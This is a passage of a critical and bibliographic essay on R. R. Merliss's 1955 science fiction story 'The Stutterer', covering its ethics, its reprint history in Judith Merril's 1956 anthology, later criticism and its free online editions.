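Jordan had a duty to deliver his prisoner, and he risked the pilot's life as well as his own on his judgment of Hall. He could have tried the milder step of calling the committee's chairman, who was on Earth just below the ship, to ask for a delay. Merliss doesn't explain why he didn't. A beginner on his first case might have doubted that anyone would listen, and the trip to Grismet would take only eighteen hours. Macrae, who had more authority and had been uneasy for longer, had kept enforcing the order.

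On Grismet, Jordan tells Macrae that he let Hall out because it was "the only decent thing to do". Macrae answers that a man should be compassionate at his own expense, not the agency's. Jordan agrees and asks Macrae to get on with firing him. Macrae then hands him the committee's message, which he has had all along, and his manner changes completely. He says he likes a man with a heart, and "if you get away with it, why then ..."

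That is a poor principle. If the committee had voted the other way, Jordan would have done exactly the same thing for the same reasons, and Macrae would probably have fired him. The vote saved his job but can't have made him right. A better defense is that he had learned something about the prisoner that the order didn't take into account, he owned up to what he did, and he was ready to lose the only work he had ever wanted. His treatment of Wilkins is harder to excuse, because Wilkins had no say in the risk.

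### What the committee grants

The committee acts quickly. Hall made his broadcast shortly before the ship left for Grismet, and the committee's message is already in Macrae's office when Jordan walks in. The committee has voted 17 to 0 to rescind the disposal order, but it promises "reasonable and humane treatment" only until its members come to Grismet, within the next month, to decide on a "permanent disposition".

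The robots don't get their freedom or any legal rights. The committee doesn't call them human, and it doesn't invite them to speak. The "safe place" where Macrae has to put them could be meant to protect the robots or to protect everyone else from them. The committee could also order the burial again, though this seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

Schwitzgebel and Garza mention a weaker version of their argument, which compares artificial beings with mammals instead of humans. The committee's terms would fit that version fairly well, since people commonly talk of humane treatment for animals. If the robots are human, as Jordan and the housewife believe, the committee owes them more, at least a reason for keeping them in custody. The danger of accidents might be a good reason, but the committee gives none in its message.

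When Jordan reads the message, nineteen robots are apparently still in cement, and Hall is still locked in the ship. Macrae pours two glasses of bourbon and asks to hear about Earth. Jordan puts his feet on the desk and starts from the beginning, and neither mentions telling Hall.

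## Reprints and reception since 1955

### The first readers

British readers got "The Stutterer" in September 1955, when Atlas Publishing reprinted the April issue of *Astounding* for one shilling and sixpence. Author Wars' *Astounding Science Fiction, September 1955* lists the British edition at 132 pages, compared with 164 in the American one. An unknown artist repainted Kelly Freas's cover, and Atlas replaced P. Schuyler Miller's book reviews with one notice of a new British book.

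American readers had already voted on the story by then. Campbell had started a monthly poll in 1938 to decide which writer in each issue would get a bonus, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Analog Readers Poll*. The results for April 1955 came out in July, according to Author Wars' *The Analytical Laboratory*. Neither source gives the ranks, so it isn't clear how Merliss did. He was competing with the first part of a Poul Anderson serial, and readers had no reason to know Merliss's name.

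All three letters in the July column were about Kingsbury's article, so they don't show what readers thought of "The Stutterer." The magazine's letter writers were usually more interested in finding scientific errors than in discussing the quality of the stories, according to Amazing Stories. They would have found much to criticize in permallium.

### Judith Merril's anthology

The story's most important reprint came about a year after its magazine publication. Judith Merril chose "The Stutterer" to open *S-F: The Year's Greatest Science-Fiction and Fantasy* (1956), the first volume of her annual collection of the best new stories for the paperback publisher Dell. Merril, a novelist and short-story writer, had been editing anthologies since 1950, and Miller had praised one of them, *Beyond the Barriers of Space and Time*, very highly in his column in the July 1955 *Astounding*.

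Dell printed 208,000 copies for the United States and 12,000 for Canada. Gnome Press, a small science fiction publisher, printed 3,000 hardbacks, apparently from the same plates. These figures come from *S-F*, a page about the book on a website that catalogs Gnome's output. The hardback cost $3.95 and the paperback 35 cents, the same price as the magazine. Gnome said on the jacket that this was the finest book it could make, but it misspelled Avram Davidson's first name on the front and left Shirley Jackson off the list of authors.

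The two publishers meant to release the book at the same time, but Dell seems to have been first. One catalog dates the paperback to April 1956 and another to May, two months before the hardback. The story was thus in paperback little more than a year after it first appeared, in what is probably its largest printing to date.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Judith Merril calls her twelve annual anthologies a sequence "of considerable importance from its beginning" and credits her with broadening the genre by looking outside the science fiction magazines. Two of the first volume's eighteen stories come from *Good Housekeeping* and *Blue Book*. The story by Merliss, a physician who had not previously published science fiction, appears ahead of those by Isaac Asimov, Theodore Sturgeon and Shirley Jackson.

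Merril didn't favor Campbell's magazine, either. Three of the eighteen stories came from *Astounding*, against six from *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. Her twelve annuals included only twelve stories from *Astounding* and fourteen more from after Campbell renamed it *Analog* in 1960, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *John W. Campbell, et al : Astounding/Analog Anthologies*. A rival series of annuals, by Everett Bleiler and T. E. Dikty, had taken 34 stories from the magazine by 1957. So Merril presumably chose "The Stutterer" because she liked it, not to fill a quota.

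Each story in the book has a short unsigned introduction, presumably by Merril. Nobody who has written about the anthology quotes the one for "The Stutterer", so we can only guess why she put it first. One clue is in Orson Welles's introduction to the book, where he describes being given a shelf of science fiction novels, disliking most of them, and preferring the short stories. He thought of science fiction and fantasy as the fables of the day, and Merril agrees in her preface. "The Stutterer" is close to a fable, with a plain moral and no need for knowledge of the genre, which would have suited someone picking up a 35-cent paperback out of curiosity.

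Merril's first novel, *Shadow on the Hearth* (1950), tells the story of a nuclear war through a suburban housewife, and according to the Encyclopedia, her best short stories are usually about people passively caught up in world-changing events. Merliss shows a butcher's customer and a cab driver receiving the robots' broadcast, but none of the committee's debate. Given her own fiction, Merril might well also have liked this approach enough to forgive much of the prose.

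In the February 1957 *Galaxy*, Floyd C. Gale took Merril's anthology as proof that some of the finest science fiction of all time was then being published, but warned that it was "a collection of unswervingly personal favorites". In *The New York Times Book Review* of November 18, 1956, J. Francis McComas quoted Merril's rule that a writer's first job is to entertain, and complained that all but "a gallant few" of her contributors had ignored it. Merliss may have been one of those few, since his story has a chase, a false alarm and a fight with a howitzer, but the surviving quotations from both reviews are about the collection as a whole. No review from the 1950s that discusses "The Stutterer" by name has been found.

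### Todd Mason's objections

The fullest criticism of the story came in 2018, when the blogger Todd Mason returned to Merril's first annual, which opens with it. He found the story "relatively clumsy" and, though not terrible, "probably the worst in the book" and a very poor choice to open it.

Mason has three main complaints, and the one about permallium is the easiest to check. He points out that Merliss never explains how anyone could shape an alloy that an atomic blast barely marks. He could have added that people in the story also make permallium into chains, nets and wall lining. The strips in the robots' heads even hold magnetic recordings, so the metal can apparently withstand a hydrogen bomb and still be easy to record on.

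Merliss could have fixed this in one sentence by saying that permallium is soft until it sets, like cement. The gap does the story little harm, because the plot depends only on people being unable to destroy the metal, not on how they work it. But Campbell was known for pressing his writers on this kind of detail, so it is odd that he let it through.

Mason also objects that Merliss switches between characters' viewpoints within a scene for no good reason. This is partly fair. During Macrae's interview with Jordan, Merliss tells the reader that Jordan is flattered by the attention, and then that Macrae is really talking to settle his own mind. The second disclosure weakens the scene because Macrae's hesitation over the word "brain" had already shown this.

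Elsewhere the jumps in viewpoint are useful. The scene with Yudovich at the power plant is funny and a little sad because the reader knows who the intruder is and the old watchman doesn't. The broadcast would be much weaker if Merliss had stayed in the control room with Hall. A stricter writer could have kept these jumps but put them between scenes, as Mason would probably have wanted.

His third complaint is that Merliss explains every action his characters take, when an editor should have cut most of the explanations. Merliss does explain a lot, but he trusts the reader to understand the two actions the plot depends on most. He doesn't say why Macrae calls after Jordan to tell him that one of the robots stutters, or what Jordan is thinking when he unlocks Hall's shackles and starts talking about trap doors.

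Mason blames the magazine as much as the author. He calls these years the start of *Astounding*'s "Tin Age", a joke on its Golden Age, when Campbell was paying more and more attention to fringe science and political editorials. He is much ruder about Everett B. Cole, who wrote the other novelette in the April issue. He also thinks highly of Merril's book, which in his view has several of the most brilliant stories the field had produced by then, so being the worst story in it is not such a disgrace.

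Mason is right about the prose. Merliss was a beginner, and it shows on most pages. But Merril was choosing stories in 1956 for a large general audience, and she could reasonably have valued the clear, memorable idea of a weapon with a frightened man's stutter over polish. Her decision to give the story first place is harder to defend, since she also had Shirley Jackson and Damon Knight to choose from.

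### "The Golem"

Mason makes his case partly by comparing "The Stutterer" with the next story in the book, Avram Davidson's "The Golem", which is also about an artificial man. He considers Davidson's story much better, though he finds its humor a bit self-satisfied. In it, a heavy, gray-faced stranger sits down uninvited on the porch of an elderly Jewish couple, the Gumbeiners, and lectures them on the natural hatred between human beings and creatures like himself. Unimpressed, they interrupt him, correct him and go on bickering about household matters.

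Mr. Gumbeiner finally hits the stranger for being rude to Mrs. Gumbeiner, and the blow cracks the stranger's head and exposes the machinery inside. Mr. Gumbeiner remembers the old stories of the golem, a clay servant that a rabbi brought to life in Prague. He repairs the damage, writes the proper letters on the creature's forehead and sends him off to mow the lawn.

Merril may have paired the two stories for contrast. People shoot Hall even though he tells them he means no harm, while Davidson's robot tries hard to terrify two old people and can't get them to listen. Davidson is also far more concise. He never has to explain what the creature is made of, because the Gumbeiners wouldn't be interested.

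Davidson's "The Golem" is the better story, as Mason says, but its ending is less cheerful after reading Merliss. The Gumbeiners deal with a dangerous robot by making him obedient, and nobody asks what he would like to do instead. Davidson can treat this as a joke because the creature is a pompous bully. Merliss chose the harder job of making the reader care what happens to the robot afterwards.

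### Missing from later anthologies

Merril didn't reprint the story herself. Her *SF: The Best of the Best* (1967) draws on her first five annuals and includes nine of the eighteen stories from the 1956 volume, among them "The Golem", according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Judith Merril : Year's Best SF*. Of the three stories in the 1956 volume that came from *Astounding*, she reprinted Mark Clifton's "Sense from Thought Divide" and Algis Budrys's "Nobody Bothers Gus" but not Merliss's.

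Merril may not have changed her mind about "The Stutterer", though leaving it out makes it look as if she had. She also left out Damon Knight's "The Country of the Kind" and James Gunn's "The Cave of Night", neither of which was weak. She had to fit five years of material into one book, and she may have preferred writers whom readers in 1967 would recognize. By then Merliss had published a novel about the plague but no more science fiction.

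Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg (not the Martin Greenberg who ran Gnome Press) later selected fourteen stories from 1955 for a series that covered the field's past year by year. Four of the fourteen, including "The Cave of Night", are also in Merril's first annual. Asimov and Greenberg left out "The Stutterer" but included two Hugo-winning stories from *Astounding* that Merril had passed over, Walter M. Miller's "The Darfsteller" and Eric Frank Russell's "Allamagoosa". One reader of Mason's review suggested that Merril's book was a varied selection rather than a "best of". Gale had said much the same in 1957.

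The Author Wars listing for Merliss's story has no new printings between 1956 and 2007. It has no translations either, although the site's page on Merliss mentions some, so their dates and languages are unclear. During those years, English-speaking readers needed an old magazine or a secondhand copy of Merril's anthology to read the story.

### The free text

"The Stutterer" came back into print because it was free to reprint. Under the American law that applied to works from 1955, copyright lapsed after 28 years unless somebody renewed it. Renewal would have been due in 1983, when Merliss was still alive. DPWiki's *PGRule6/AstoundingNotes*, kept by volunteers who prepare old magazines for the free online library Project Gutenberg, lists 1955 among the periods for which they found no renewals for *Astounding*, but advises others to double-check.

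Project Gutenberg released the text on September 5, 2007. ValdeBooks published a 36-page paperback in 2010, priced at $4.99. In 2014 LibriVox, whose volunteers record books that are out of copyright, included the story in its fiftieth collection of short science fiction.

The Gutenberg page for Merliss's story shows 345 downloads in thirty days, or eleven or twelve a day. At that rate, it would take about fifty years to match Dell's American print run. Still, this is a small but steady readership for a story that had not been published since the Eisenhower administration. Other sites have copied the text, so the total number of readers is probably higher.

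### Mistaken descriptions

Apart from Mason's few paragraphs, no critic seems to have discussed the story at length. These new readers instead find booksellers' and websites' descriptions of it, several of which are wrong.

The bookseller Blackwell's carries a publisher's synopsis that describes the story as being about mental illness and "the speculative frontiers of alien contact". Nobody in the story is mentally ill, and humans have lived alongside other species long enough that a squirrel-like delegate chairs a Senate committee. The synopsis does mention telepathy, so whoever wrote it may have worked from the title, the library subject headings and the fact that Merliss was a doctor. It also describes the work as selected by scholars as "culturally important", without naming any of them.

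Loyal Books, a site that offers free texts and recordings, describes a different plot on its page for Merliss's story. The review there praises a "powerful novel" about a young man named Thomas who has a speech disorder, unsympathetic peers and some empathetic friends, but finds the middle sections a little slow. The story's actual opening, in which a fugitive buys a rocket ticket to Earth, appears directly below the review.

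Gutenberg's summary, which the site labels as computer-generated, is more accurate. It describes Hall, Jordan and the escape correctly, but it presents stuttering as common to the robots, when only Hall is known to stutter. It also describes the other robots as still in hiding, when the hunters have already caught most of them.

It also concludes that the story is about the complexities of "artificial intelligence". Merliss could hardly have used that phrase, which dates from a research proposal of August 1955, four months after his story came out. The phrase doesn't fit the story very well either, because the robots' minds are copies of human ones.
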